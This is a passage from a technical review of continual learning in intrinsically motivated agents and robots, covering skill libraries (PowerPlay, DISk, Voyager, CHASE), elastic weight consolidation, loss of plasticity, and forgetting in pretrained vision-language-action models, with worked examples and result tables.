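1. Propose a new task $T_i$ together with a modified program $s_i$.
2. Check that $s_i$ can solve $T_i$ and that $s_{i-1}$ can't.
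3. Check that $s_i$ still solves $T_1,\dots,T_{i-1}$.
4. If both checks succeed, store the task and the new program. Otherwise, try another pair.

The search accepts the first pair that passes, so it favours tasks that are quick to invent, solve and check. A new task can also be solving an old one with less time or memory, so the program can improve its skills as well as keep them.

Checking old tasks can take a long time. A robot that re-tested every old skill before accepting a new one would need *n*(*n* − 1)/2 tests to reach *n* skills, even if every candidate passed. For 2,000 skills, that is about two million tests, which would take nearly four years at one minute each.

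Schmidhuber suggests recording which parts of the program each task uses, so that a change requires re-testing only the tasks that depend on the changed parts. A stricter version forbids changes to any part already in use. New skills may call old ones but can only add new parts, so the old tasks remain solvable without re-testing. In the simplest form of this version, every task has its own piece of code, and the program no longer solves new tasks just by generalising from old ones.

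In a changing world, the program can't recreate the original conditions, so it can only check whether it would still produce the same actions in response to the recorded observations. If a drawer now sticks, a robot could pass this check and still fail to open it. Schmidhuber counts the same goal in a changed environment as a new task.

In *First Experiments with PowerPlay*, Srivastava, Steunebrink and Schmidhuber (2012) tried the scheme on a network with 1,120 connections that moved a small window over a photograph of Lugano. Each task was to reach a particular internal state and then halt. In eight hours on an ordinary PC, the network invented 67 new action sequences, some of them 27 steps long. It also found 273 ways to simplify itself without losing earlier skills. A typical task used about 600 connections, but learning a new one changed only 2.9 on average, because small changes take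 less time to check.

The network kept all its skills because the loop would have rejected any change that lost one. The photograph never changed, so the check was exact. Srivastava and colleagues set no outside tasks, so it is unclear whether the invented skills were useful for anything else. Schmidhuber later applied the idea to a single recurrent network that can add or remove neurons as it learns (*One Big Net For Everything*, 2018).

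### One frozen network per skill

Shafiullah and Pinto (2022), in *One After Another*, built the stricter kind of protection into an agent that invents its own movements. Their method, DISk (Discovery of Incremental Skills), learns one skill at a time, each with its own network. For skill number *M*, it maximises

$$\mathcal{F}(\theta_M)=H(\bar S)-H(S_M)+H(A\mid S_M),$$

where *H* measures spread. The first term is the spread of the states visited by all *M* skills together, so the new skill gains by going where the others don't. The second is the spread of the new skill's own states, which should be small so that the skill does the same thing each time. The last term keeps its actions varied, as many standard algorithms do.

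DISk estimates the first two terms from distances. It describes each state by the agent's velocity and pays the reward

$$r=\beta\,d_{\text{old}}-\alpha\,d_{\text{own}}.$$

Here $d_{\text{old}}$ is the distance to the third-nearest state in a sample from earlier skills, $d_{\text{own}}$ is the distance to the third-nearest of the new skill's own recent states, and α and β keep the two terms similar in size. Suppose the household robot can already drive east and north at one metre per second. If it starts driving west at the same speed, its velocity differs from the nearest old one by about 1.4. With $d_{\text{own}}$ at 0.1 and both weights at 1, it receives a reward of about 1.3. Driving east again would give a reward of about −0.1.

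The full procedure is as follows:

1. Run every stored skill in the current environment and record the states it visits.
2. Create a new network. Give it the experience collected by earlier skills, with rewards recalculated for the new skill.
3. Train the new network for a set number of steps.
4. Freeze it, add it to the store and start again.

Because the old skills run again each time, the comparison reflects what they do now. If a broken wheel stopped the robot from driving east, no stored skill would produce that velocity any more, and a new skill could earn a reward for restoring it. This inference from the reward suggests how an agent with frozen skills could replace those that no longer work.

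### Skills for a changing body and world

Shafiullah and Pinto compared DISk with DIAYN, which trains all its skills at once, and with Off-DADS, which rewards skills for having predictable and distinct effects. DIAYN and Off-DADS each use one network for all skills.

In one experiment, DISk learned ten skills on Ant, a simulated four-legged robot surrounded by 40 blocks that gradually disappeared during training. The experiment tested three rates of disappearance. At all three, DISk's skills went in more directions and ended farther apart than those of Off-DADS, which learned to leave through the first opening and largely ignored the later ones. DISk had the most trouble when the blocks disappeared fastest, because the surroundings changed too much while a single skill was training.

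In another experiment, one of Ant's legs stopped responding, and a different leg failed after every million steps. DISk learned 20 skills over ten million steps. At the end, Off-DADS did best with the most recent leg failure, and its skills for the other failures had got worse. Each DISk skill still worked with the failure it had trained on. Shafiullah and Pinto show this by plotting the robot's paths, without calculating a forgetting score. They also ran every skill under every failure, so the agent never had to recognise which leg was broken and choose a matching skill.

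They then tested four simulated bodies in unchanging environments, measuring diversity by how far apart the skills ended.

| Body | Skills | Average steps per skill | Most diverse skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 20 | 125,000 | DIAYN and Off-DADS, both ahead of DISk |
| Hopper | 50 | 50,000 | DISk |
| Swimmer | 10 | 250,000 | DISk |
| Ant | 10 | 500,000 | DISk |

Shafiullah and Pinto attribute the HalfCheetah result partly to the separate networks, which can't share what they learn. Stored experience partly makes up for this. In a test with Ant, later skills were much more diverse when their training included data from earlier ones.

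A second network could also reuse the skills, learning to steer Ant to chosen points by picking one every ten steps. It usually learned this within 100,000 to 200,000 steps with DISk's skills, compared with about 500,000 with Off-DADS's, and never learned it with DIAYN's.

Separate networks explain only part of DISk's advantage. DIAYN improved when each skill had its own network. But ten separate networks trained in parallel on DISk's objective learned nothing useful, probably because each one's reward kept changing as the others changed. Freezing the old skills gives each new one a fixed set to differ from.

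Storing the policies takes little space at this scale. Each has two hidden layers of 256 units, so 2,000 of them would fit in about a gigabyte, though policies that process camera images would need far more. Rerunning the old skills is a greater burden, because DISk collects 10,000 steps from each of them before it starts a new one. With 1,000 stored skills, that would take ten million steps, twenty times the average that Ant needed to learn one. Freezing also preserves skills of little value. In the unchanging environment, Ant's first two skills were standing still and flipping over.

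### Planning over skills without resets

An agent with many skills could choose among them by simulating what each would do. Lu, Abbeel and colleagues (2020) developed this approach in *Reset-Free Lifelong Learning with Skill-Space Planning* for robots that nobody puts back on their feet after a fall. They first showed that continued training can be harmful without resets. Agents that had learned to hop almost perfectly all failed badly when they kept training this way.

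Their method, Lifelong Skill Planning, learns a world model from real experience and uses it both to practise skills and to choose between them:

1. It takes a stored state, and a separate network picks a skill *z* worth practising there.
2. The world model simulates one step of that skill.
3. The policy receives an intrinsic reward if the result is typical of that skill and unusual for others.
4. To act, the agent simulates many sequences of skills, scores them by the reward for its current task, takes the first action of the best plan and then plans again.

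The intrinsic reward is

$$\tilde r=\log\frac{q(s'\mid s,z)}{\frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L}q(s'\mid s,z_i)},$$

where *q* estimates the probability of reaching state *s*′ and the average is over *L* randomly chosen skills. If the probability is 0.8 under the chosen skill and 0.2 on average, the reward is log 4, or about 1.39. A penalty replaces the reward when the networks in the world model disagree too much. Plan2Explore pays the agent to seek out such disagreement, while this method keeps it among movements whose effects it can predict.

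Lu and colleagues tested simulated robots whose target speed changed during their lifetime. Most runs of their method stayed upright and adapted immediately, but two comparison methods that didn't plan were unstable. Planning over individual actions also did worse, because small errors in the world model accumulated. The hopping robot needed to plan 180 steps ahead.

Lu and colleagues' method uses a single policy to produce all of its skills, and this policy normally keeps training instead of being frozen. People supply the reward for each task. In one test, however, the agent learned its skills entirely from stored data and then stopped updating them. It scored between 0.81 and 0.88 on three hopping tasks, where 1 is the reference level, while planning over individual actions scored at most 0.49. A fixed set of skills can therefore serve several tasks, but Lu and colleagues did not test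 whether particular skills survive when training continues.

### A library that keeps changing

Separate skills can still be forgotten if they keep training. *LOTUS* (Wan, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) showed this with robots that learn from human demonstrations. LOTUS cuts each demonstration into segments, uses those that resemble an existing skill to update it, and creates new skills from the rest. Another network chooses which skill to use and gives it a subgoal. To prevent forgetting, LOTUS also trains on five stored demonstrations from each earlier task.

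They compared versions with and without this replay on ten simulated manipulation tasks:

| Method | Success just after learning | Average later loss |
|---|---|---|
| One network, no replay | 55% | 70 points |
| Skill library, no replay | 56% | 73 points |
| Skill library with replay | 61% | 30 points |

Without replay, the library forgot about as much as the single network. The loss can exceed the average success in the other column because Wan and colleagues average the two measures differently.

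Changing the library also has benefits. On a real robot, LOTUS learned a skill from putting a bowl on an oven tray, then used it in an earlier task, putting bread on the tray. Frozen skills would allow this too, as long as the network that chooses between them can still learn. But LOTUS is not intrinsically motivated, since people choose and demonstrate every task. Wan and colleagues also expect the stored demonstrations to take up too much memory once there are thousands of tasks.

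### Voyager's stored programs

Voyager, a Minecraft agent by Wang, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Voyager*, proposes its own goals and stores its skills as computer programs. It relies on the language model GPT-4, whose weights never change. *VoyagerVision* (2025), a successor that studies the use of visual information, divides the original system into three roles:

- A curriculum agent proposes the next task from the agent's surroundings, possessions and past results. Its instructions are to discover as many diverse things as possible.
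- An action agent writes a program for the task, runs it and corrects it using error messages and feedback from the game.
- A critic judges whether the program succeeded. If so, Voyager adds it to the library.

Voyager indexes each program by an embedding of its description. For a new task, it retrieves the five programs whose descriptions match most closely, which it can call or adapt. After four unsuccessful rounds, Voyager moves on to another task.

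Wang and colleagues tested skill reuse by emptying the agent's inventory, placing it in a new world and giving it four unfamiliar tasks. The table shows the average number of prompting rounds it needed, with three attempts per task.

| Task | With the library | Without the library |
|---|---|---|
| Diamond pickaxe | 19 | 36, with one failure |
| Golden sword | 18 | 30 |
| Lava bucket | 21 | 27 |
| Compass | 18 | 26 |

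The library also helped a different agent, AutoGPT, which solved none of the tasks by itself but succeeded in 4 of 12 attempts with Voyager's programs. During exploration, a version of Voyager without the library tended to stop making progress in the later stages.

Wang and colleagues write that Voyager's library alleviates catastrophic forgetting. Storing a program does preserve its text, but their main experiments counted new discoveries and solved new tasks, without testing whether the agent could still find and carry out old skills. A program written in a forest might fail in a desert, and the library would keep any faulty program that the critic wrongly approved. Voyager also acts through ready-made commands, such as those for mining a block or crafting an item, so it never has to retain the fine movements that a household robot needs.

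### Robots that build their own libraries

By late 2026, several robot systems had combined such libraries with physical skills, though people usually still chose the main task. In Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CHASE*, a user might ask for a mug, and the robot decides where to look and which missing skills to learn. It ranks each possible investigation *u* by

$$V_{\text{info}}(u)+\eta V_{\text{skill}}(u)-\lambda C(u),$$

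which combines the expected reduction in uncertainty, the share of other pending investigations that a new skill would make possible, and the cost.

When a robot using CHASE is looking for a mug that may be in a drawer it can't open, a general-purpose model makes several attempts to open the drawer. The robot trains a small policy on the parts that worked, and adds it to the library only if it succeeds with objects, positions and viewpoints set aside for testing. Each entry records the conditions under which the policy works. The library then stays frozen while the robot is tested on reusing its skills. CHASE completed 50–80% of tasks, depending on the scene, when the robot didn't know where the object was and lacked a skill it needed.

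Xie, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Explore, Execute, Evolve*, gave a robot a library of written advice and code. People set the main tasks, but the agent chose what to investigate along the way, such as the height of a table. The researchers compared four language models on ten simulated tasks, with 40 trials per condition. The results table shows success on the first attempt.

| Model | No library | One skill, from the same task | Up to three skills |
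|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 72.5% | 92.5% | 97.5% |
| Fable 5.1 | 85.0% | 90.0% | 97.5% |
| Opus 5 | 60.0% | 67.5% | 80.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27.5% | 67.5% | 52.5% |

Every model did better with a library than without one, but access to more skills made GPT-5.6 Sol less reliable. In a separate test, the same skill from a different task raised Sol's success rate from 30% to 44% but lowered Opus 5's from 60% to 56%, although Opus finished much faster.

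On hard tasks with real robot arms, GPT-6 Astra's success rate rose from 80% to 88% with one skill from the same task. Xie and colleagues also gave a weaker model, Kimi K3, skills written by the other four models, and its eventual success rate rose from 48% to between 80% and 94%. A frozen skill in this form can be copied to another agent, which is much harder with a skill spread across a shared network.

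### Finding the right skill

A stored skill is useful only if the agent calls it at the right time. Suppose a task needs *m* skills in a row. If the agent picks the right one with probability *q* each time, and each succeeds with probability *p*, it completes the task with probability

$$(qp)^m,$$

assuming that the steps are independent and a wrong choice always fails. With three skills and *p* = 0.9, the robot succeeds 63% of the time if *q* is 0.95, but only 37% if *q* falls to 0.8. Every stored skill still works as well as before. In a test of whole tasks, however, the loss would look like forgetting.

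The clearest measurements of this problem come from software agents. *EconSkills* (2026) tested an agent that looked up economic data on the web, using a library of 50 written skills. The agent completed 28.1% of 360 tasks without any skills, 11.4% with the whole library in its instructions, and 28.3% when given only the five most relevant skills. Retrieval raised success from 44% to 48% on tasks closely related to a stored skill. On the other tasks, every way of supplying skills lowered success, and suggesting a single skill that the agent was free to ignore lowered it from 16.7% to 11.4%.

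Agents can also overlook a skill they need. *Skill-Use* (2026) varied the library's size from one skill to 30 and found the main drop between one and ten. In most failures with larger libraries, the agent called no skill. It rarely called the wrong one, and when it did, it was mainly because the skills' descriptions were broad and overlapped.

Larger libraries need better search. *Dynamic Agent Skills* (2026), a survey, cites a study in which performance fell sharply beyond roughly 64 to 128 skills. *Comparative Approaches to Agent Retrieval over Large Skill Libraries* (2026) examined a collection of 690 skills and concluded that retrieval "is not solved". Adding a graph of the links between related skills did not improve retrieval. A robot with 2,000 skills would far exceed the library sizes at which software agents already have trouble, though these numbers may not carry over to robots,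 whose cameras and sense of touch offer other clues about which skill fits.

### Changing a skill without breaking it

Freezing a stored skill guarantees that it will respond to the same input in the same way, but only if everything the skill depends on also stays fixed. If a frozen drawer policy receives its input from a vision network that keeps training, its behaviour can still change. A stored program can break when the agent edits a program that the stored one calls.

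Freezing also prevents the continued improvement that Aubret and colleagues include in their definition of continual learning. Many recent systems therefore revise their libraries. In *Reconstruct, Practice, Go Real* (2026), agents build their own simulated practice tasks from recorded data and use their failures to correct a shared library. In one case, a robot kept knocking a bottle against the wall of a bin. After the system added a check of the whole path, success rose from one trial in five to all five.

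Such a correction may harm other tasks that use the same skill, a problem PowerPlay addresses by re-testing. *Selm* (2026) uses a looser check. It lets a system add, edit or delete skills, and keeps the version of the library that scores best on a set of selection tasks. Losing a skill that those tasks seldom require would hardly affect the score. *A Comprehensive Survey on Agent Skills* (2026) adds that existing systems have no general way to keep their search indexes up to date as skills change.

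*Skill-V* (2026) keeps numbered versions of each skill with a statement of when the skill applies, and revises the statement if results contradict it. A household robot could do the same when its owners replace some of the drawers. It could leave the old movements frozen, restrict them to drawers with handles, and learn a separate skill for doors that open when pushed. If it later improved the old skill, it could store the new version beside the original and return to the original if the change turned out badly. But each version would add another similar entry to the library, and the robot would have to tell them apart.

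## Protecting weights, preserving the ability to learn, and starting from pretrained models

Freezing a network protects all of its weights, including the many that a skill hardly depends on. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) instead keeps one network for all skills and makes weights harder to change the more important they are to earlier skills.

### Stiff weights and loose weights

Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, based the method on the fact that many settings of a large network's weights perform equally well. There is probably a setting that folds towels close to the one that opens drawers. Let θ* be the household robot's weights when it finishes training on the drawer. While it trains on towels, it minimises

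$$L(\theta)=L_{\text{towel}}(\theta)+\sum_i\frac{\lambda}{2}F_i\,(\theta_i-\theta_i^{*})^2.$$

The sum acts like a spring on each weight, pulling it back towards its old value. The Fisher information, $F_i$, sets the stiffness of each spring. It is an average of squared gradients on the drawer data, and estimates how sharply performance on the drawer task would drop if weight *i* changed. The number λ sets how much the old skill matters compared with the new one.

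The penalty comes from Bayes' rule. If the two sets of data are independent, then

$$\log p(\theta\mid\text{both})=\log p(\text{towel}\mid\theta)+\log p(\theta\mid\text{drawer})+\text{constant}.$$

The middle term contains everything the robot needs from the drawer data, so the robot could discard the data if it knew that term exactly. Kirkpatrick and colleagues approximate the term with a bell curve centred on θ*. The curve is narrow for weights with high Fisher information and wide for the rest.

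Suppose the network has only two weights, both equal to 1 after the drawer training, with Fisher information of 10 and 0.1. Folding towels requires the weights to add up to 4, and the towel error is half the square of the shortfall. With λ = 1, the results are as follows.

| Protection during towel training | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Towel error | Estimated damage to drawer skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
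| None | 2.00 | 2.00 | 0.00 | 5.05 |
| Equal springs of average stiffness | 1.28 | 1.28 | 1.03 | 0.41 |
| EWC | 1.02 | 2.80 | 0.02 | 0.16 |

Penalizing changes to every weight equally protects the drawer skill fairly well but prevents the robot from learning to fold towels. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) penalizes changes to important weights more strongly, so nearly all the change occurs in the unimportant weight.

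Kirkpatrick and colleagues found the same pattern when a network learned to recognise handwritten digits with the pixels shuffled differently for each task. Ordinary training made the network forget the old tasks, and holding every weight equally strongly to its old value kept it from learning new ones. With EWC, it learned many tasks with only a modest rise in errors. A replication with the same title, *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (Loke, Quadri and colleagues, 2025), confirmed that EWC greatly reduces forgetting on such tasks and makes new learning slightly less efficient.

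### When should the robot consolidate?

EWC must be told when a task ends, because it then computes the Fisher information and records the weights to protect. But an autotelic robot might try a drawer in one episode, a cup in the next and a towel after that.

If it added a penalty after every episode, the springs would accumulate. *n* springs of stiffness *F* act like one spring of stiffness *nF*, anchored at the average of the recorded weights. In the example above, the loose weight would be as stiff after 100 episodes as the important weight was after one. Many of the anchors would also be weights recorded while the robot was still failing. Adding the penalty only after the robot had mastered a skill would avoid this, but would leave the skill unprotected until then. The springs would also resist later improvements to the drawer skill that required changing important weights.

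One advantage of rapid switching is that it mixes the training data, which reduces forgetting. The harder case is a robot that shifts from practicing with drawers to practicing with towels over several weeks, with no clear moment to consolidate what it has learned.

Kirkpatrick and colleagues built an agent that works without being told where tasks begin and end. It played ten Atari games in random order, returning to each several times. It kept a statistical model of what the screen looked like for each game, and added a model when a new one fit recent images better than the existing ones. When it detected a switch between games, it computed a new penalty, but only for games it had already played for 20 million frames.

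They scored each game from 0 for random play to 1 for human level or better, and added up the ten scores. The total stayed below 1 without EWC, but with it the agent learned to play several games. Telling the agent which game it was playing improved its score only modestly. The agent also had a separate replay buffer for each game it detected and a small number of weights specific to each game, so EWC was not its only protection against forgetting.

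Atari games look very different from one another, whereas a drawer and a cup may appear in the same view of the kitchen, so the view alone may not identify the task. However, an autotelic robot has already selected the goal it is pursuing. It still needs a rule for when to consolidate, and could, for example, do so when progress on a goal levels off. The EWC experiments described here did not test such a rule or use self-chosen goals or intrinsic rewards. Pan and colleagues list continual reinforcement learning without task boundaries as future work.

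### Networks that stop learning

After enough training, a network may also learn new things poorly, even if it has forgotten nothing. Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024), in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, demonstrated this loss of plasticity in long sequences of tasks.

Their first experiment used ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. Each task was to tell two kinds of object apart, such as cats and houses, using 1,200 training images and 200 test images. The tasks stayed equally difficult on average, so a decline in performance meant the network was getting worse at learning. In early tasks, the network classified up to 88% of test images correctly. By the 2,000th task, it did little better than a simple linear network, and with some settings it did worse. These results are averages over 30 runs.

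In another experiment, Dohare and colleagues trained a network to recognise five kinds of image, then added five more at a time until there were 100. At each stage, they compared it with a network trained from scratch on the same images. Earlier training helped at first but hurt after 40 kinds, and by the end the continually trained network was 5% less accurate.

They also trained a simulated four-legged robot to walk, using the standard algorithm PPO. When the friction of the floor changed every two million steps, the robot adapted less well each time. With constant friction, it improved for about three million steps, then got worse, and after 20 million steps it failed in every episode.

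Inside the networks, many units had become inactive, others had become similar to each other, and weights had grown large. Dohare and colleagues could slow the decline by penalising large weights, but their main remedy was continual backpropagation, which replaces a few little-used units during ordinary training. It tracks how much each unit contributes to the next layer:

$$u_i\leftarrow\eta\,u_i+(1-\eta)\,|h_i|\sum_k|w_{ik}|.$$

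Here $h_i$ is the unit's output, $w_{ik}$ are its outgoing weights, and η = 0.99 makes $u_i$ a running average. The algorithm then works as follows:

1. Find the unit with the lowest contribution among those old enough to have had a chance to become useful.
2. Give it new random incoming weights.
3. Set its outgoing weights to zero, so that the new unit doesn't disturb the network's output at first.
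4. Protect the new unit from replacement for a set number of updates.

Replacements are rare. In the experiment with 100 kinds of image, continual backpropagation replaced about one unit every 200 updates in a layer of 512, which was enough to eliminate the loss of plasticity. In the walking task with constant friction, continual backpropagation with a small penalty on large weights kept the robot improving for all 50 million steps.

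A robot that selects goals by learning progress would probably also neglect new goals if it lost plasticity, because it would make no progress on them. Dohare and colleagues set all the tasks themselves and rewarded the walking robot for moving forward, so their experiments did not involve self-chosen goals or intrinsic rewards.

### Sutton's claim that forgetting is curable

Richard Sutton, who helped develop continual backpropagation, believes that related ideas can also solve forgetting. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, a 2026 podcast interview, he called catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" with the right algorithm. He and Javed, his former student, have founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that keep learning from experience.

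In Sutton's proposal, each weight has its own learned step size, so most weights barely move in response to a new example. The system also keeps generating new units and testing whether they are useful, as continual backpropagation does. Javed added that existing models can't simply adopt these algorithms, and that a new model would have to train with them from scratch because it must learn how to learn as well as acquire knowledge.

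Separate step sizes could help in the two-weight example. If the important weight takes steps 100 times smaller than the other, training on towels moves the weights to about 1.02 and 2.98. The towel error is zero and the estimated damage to the drawer skill is 0.20, close to the result with EWC. The robot needs no task boundary for this, so the method would suit an agent that keeps changing goals. But nothing pulls a weight back to its old value, so many small steps in the same direction could still destroy a skill. The robot also has to learn suitable step sizes.

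Sutton said they hope to achieve a massively better form of continual learning in the next couple of years. He and Javed gave no measurements of retention in the interview, and the published results on continual backpropagation don't include any either. In the ImageNet experiment, Dohare and colleagues tested the network on each task only right after training on it. In the experiment with 100 kinds of image, they kept training on the old kinds to study plasticity separately from forgetting.

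Continual backpropagation might cause a robot to forget a skill it doesn't practise. Suppose a unit is active only when the robot opens drawers. During 500 updates on towels, the running average of the unit's contribution would fall to less than 1% of its earlier value, making the unit a likely candidate for replacement.

### Pretrained robot models with a small memory

Stronger evidence of retention comes from models that have learned a great deal before the sequence of tasks begins. A vision-language-action model takes camera images and a written instruction and produces movements for a robot. It is usually trained first on images and text from the internet, then on recorded robot demonstrations.

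Liu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning*, compared two such models, Pi0 and GR00T N1.5, each with about three billion parameters, with three small policies of 15 to 26 million parameters that had little or no pretraining. All five learned from demonstrations in LIBERO, a benchmark of simulated manipulation tasks.

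The experiments used four suites of ten tasks. In LIBERO-Spatial, the robot picks up a bowl from different places. In LIBERO-Object, it puts different groceries in a basket, and in LIBERO-Goal, it pursues different goals in the same scene. LIBERO-10 varies almost everything, with tasks such as putting a mug in a microwave and closing the door. Each model learned the ten tasks of a suite in a fixed order. It kept 10, 100 or 1,000 recorded steps from each earlier task for replay, or about 0.2%, 2% or 20% of the data. Half of its training examples came from this memory.

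The table shows how many percentage points success on a task fell, on average across the first three suites, after the model went on to later tasks.

| Model | 10 steps per task | 100 steps per task | 1,000 steps per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pi0 | 58 | 12 | 0 |
| GR00T N1.5 | 75 | 18 | 2 |
| Small diffusion policy | 78 | 52 | 10 |
| Small transformer | 71 | 46 | 26 |
| Small vision transformer | 60 | 49 | 19 |

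The large models forgot almost nothing with 1,000 steps. The models differed most in how much they forgot with 100 steps, and 10 steps were too few for any of them.

LIBERO-10 was harder. With 100 steps per task, GR00T's success rate fell 53 points from about 85% just after learning a task, a loss of roughly three-fifths. The small transformer's rate fell 38 points from 40%, a loss of nearly all its ability. With 1,000 steps, GR00T lost 6 points and Pi0 improved by 7.

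Replay was essential to these results. Without it, Pi0 lost 70 points on LIBERO-Object and 56 on LIBERO-10. EWC reduced those losses only to 61 and 54, and did not consistently help GR00T. Kessler and colleagues had also found that a penalty on weight changes worked poorly for Continual-Dreamer.

### What pretraining contributes

Liu and colleagues also trained three versions of Pi0 that differed only in their starting point. With 1,000 stored steps per task, none forgot much, but they differed greatly in how well they learned new tasks.

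| Starting point | Average success on three suites | Average later loss |
|---|---|---|
| Images, text and robot data | 86% | −3 points |
| Images and text only | 90% | 2 points |
| No pretraining | 66% | −4 points |

Pretraining therefore mainly helps the model learn when there is plenty of replay, and matters more for retention when the replay memory is small. Larger models also retain old tasks better. Among models trained from scratch, the smallest lost 11 points on old tasks on average, while the largest gained 5.

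Much of what a pretrained model seems to forget may also remain in the network. Liu and colleagues trained Pi0 with only 10 stored steps per task until its performance on an earlier task had declined, then retrained its vision and language component on that task. Pi0 regained its earlier peak in 6–11% of the original training time, while the small transformer needed 33–187%.

This would greatly reduce the occasional practice needed by a robot that monitors its own skills. If learning to open a drawer took 2,000 attempts and recovery took 7% of that, the robot could restore the skill in 140 attempts. However, Liu and colleagues retrained the model on the full set of original demonstrations, whereas a self-directed robot would have to produce successful attempts itself.

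### Real robots and altered rooms

Zhu, Hong and colleagues (2026) argue in *Can Vision-Language-Action Models Learn from Real-World Data Continually without Forgetting?* that simulated benchmarks make these models look more resistant to forgetting than they are, because the tasks resemble each other and some may have been in the pretraining data. Earlier studies also scaled the robot's movements using data from the whole sequence, including tasks the robot had not yet encountered.

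Pi0.5, a successor to Pi0, was trained on two sequences of tasks with real robot arms: five one-armed tasks, such as hanging up a cup, and five two-armed tasks, such as folding a T-shirt. Tasks were scored from 0 to 100, with partial credit for completing some of the steps. Without replay, scores on earlier tasks fell by an average of 81 points in the one-armed sequence and 69 in the two-armed one. With replay, they rose by 1.5 and 1.9 points.

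The replay buffer was small, holding about 4% of the demonstrations from each task by the end of five tasks. How often training drew on the buffer mattered more than its size, at least in the range tested. In the one-armed sequence, drawing 5% of training batches from the buffer left an average loss of 21 points, while drawing 20% removed the loss. Drawing half of the batches from it protected old skills even better but interfered with new ones.

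A mixed sequence of all ten tasks caused more trouble. Training on one-armed tasks suppressed the movements of the idle arm, and the robot lost two-armed skills even with 20% replay. Zhu and colleagues raised replay to 30% and replayed two-armed tasks twice as often as one-armed ones, which reduced the average loss to 2.7 points. A robot that invents its own goals would have to discover such imbalances itself.

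These results agree with those of Liu and colleagues more than Zhu and colleagues suggest. In both studies, models that learned from demonstrations forgot a lot without replay and very little with enough replay.

In *Near-Zero Forgetting Is Not Enough*, Ruiz, Tuytelaars and colleagues (2026) found a more serious limitation. They repeated the experiment with Pi0 and 1,000 stored steps per task, and again saw almost no forgetting in the original scenes. They then tested the same skills with changes such as different lighting, camera positions, object layouts or instruction wording.

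| Suite | Average loss in original scenes | Average loss in altered scenes |
|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-Spatial | 2.6 points | 40 points |
| LIBERO-Object | −0.5 points | 48 points |
| LIBERO-Goal | −1.7 points | 42 points |
| LIBERO-10 | −3.6 points | 16 points |

Success in the altered scenes often fell to almost zero after the model had learned one or two more tasks. The loss on LIBERO-10 was smaller, but the model still rarely succeeded at older tasks in altered scenes, so it had lost most of what ability it had. Ruiz and colleagues could still extract the positions of objects from the model's internal activity, but a decoder fitted to the original scenes no longer worked. They suggest that the information remained in a form the model could not use.

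The replay buffer contained only the original scenes, so it may have preserved a narrow version of each skill. A household robot could pass every test in its usual kitchen but fail to open a drawer after someone moved a lamp. Ruiz and colleagues tested one model in a single run per suite, so it is unclear how general the effect is.

### Reinforcement learning without replay

Pretrained models may not need replay if they learn from their own attempts. In *Simple Recipe Works*, Hu, Shim and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train OpenVLA-OFT, a seven-billion-parameter model, on one LIBERO task after another. The model received a reward only for success and had no access to earlier tasks. Across three suites, its performance on earlier tasks fell by at most 1 percentage point on average, and in one suite it rose by 2.4 points. The model also retained its skills well in a sequence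 of 30 tasks.

Plain training did better than EWC on all three suites. On LIBERO-Spatial, average success at the end was 81% with plain training and 66% with EWC, because EWC's penalty restricted new learning.

Hu and colleagues then removed one ingredient at a time:

| Version, tested on LIBERO-Spatial | Final success | Average later loss |
|---|---|---|
| Original method | 81% | 0.3 points |
| Demonstrations instead of reinforcement learning | 30% | 79 points |
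| Network with 12 million parameters | 13% | 11 points |
| All weights trainable | 7% | 41 points |

The small network's later loss looks modest only because it did so badly at new tasks. Its success rate was about 67% before this training.

Each ingredient probably protects old skills in a different way. Reinforcement learning of this kind trains on what the model currently does, so it shifts probability gradually among actions the model already tries. Demonstrations can force it to imitate actions that it would almost never have taken. The original method also uses low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which adds a restricted update to each weight matrix:

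$$W=W_0+BA.$$

The pretrained matrix $W_0$ stays fixed while the much smaller matrices $B$ and $A$ are trained. Hu and colleagues found that this kept any one layer from changing disproportionately.

A large network also gives new learning more room to avoid old knowledge. Hu and colleagues measured the overlap using the Fisher information on which EWC relies:

$$E_F=\frac{\sum_i F_i\,g_i^2}{\sum_i g_i^2},$$

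where $g_i$ is the new task's gradient for weight *i*, and the largest $F_i$ is scaled to 1. The value is high when new learning pushes on weights that matter for old knowledge. It was 0.16 in the small network and 0.02 in the large one.

These findings are encouraging for autotelic agents, which also learn from their own attempts. But OpenVLA-OFT already succeeded in more than half of its attempts in each suite before training, and it would rarely receive a reward for a skill it could not yet perform at all. Novelty rewards would encourage exploration in such cases, but they might also push the model towards unusual actions and weaken the protection gradual change provides. None of the studies of pretrained models described here tested this. People chose the tasks and their order, and the models learned from demonstrations or rewards for success, without intrinsic rewards.

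## What the benchmarks test and what they leave out

Most benchmarks for continual learning measure whether an agent keeps its skills across tasks that people have chosen. Benchmarks for intrinsically motivated agents let the agent choose what to practise, but they mostly measure how well it handles new tasks afterwards. An agent could do well on both kinds and still lose skills because of how it chooses what to practise.

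### Sequences of assigned tasks

Wołczyk and colleagues built Continual World from 50 simulated robot-arm tasks. They picked ten of medium difficulty, such as hammering and closing a window, and gave the robot a million steps on each. The full test runs through the list twice, for a total of 20 tasks. The reward gives credit for partial progress, so the robot doesn't need curiosity to find out what to do. The robot also has a separate output layer for each task, and the experimenter's program selects the right one. A robot that kept inventing goals would need a new output layer for every goal, or some way to share layers between goals.

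In one of their side results, training on a task twice in a row sometimes helped surprisingly little, mainly because the program emptied the replay buffer before the second session. This matters for a robot that returns to the same goals.

*CORA* contains several sequences of tasks. One cycles five times through six Atari games, another does the same with six Procgen games, and a third has 15 navigation tasks in MiniHack. CHORES, a group of four sequences in a realistic home simulator, is the closest to the household robot. These sequences vary the room, the chore or the object, and the agent sees a picture of the result it should produce. The agent has 12 actions, such as moving ahead or putting an object down, and the program automatically selects the correct object for any action that needs one, so an agent could do well at CHORES without being able to grasp anything.

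*LIBERO* (2023) supplied the ten-task sequences for several of the experiments on pretrained robot models. Its software can generate an unlimited number of further manipulation tasks.

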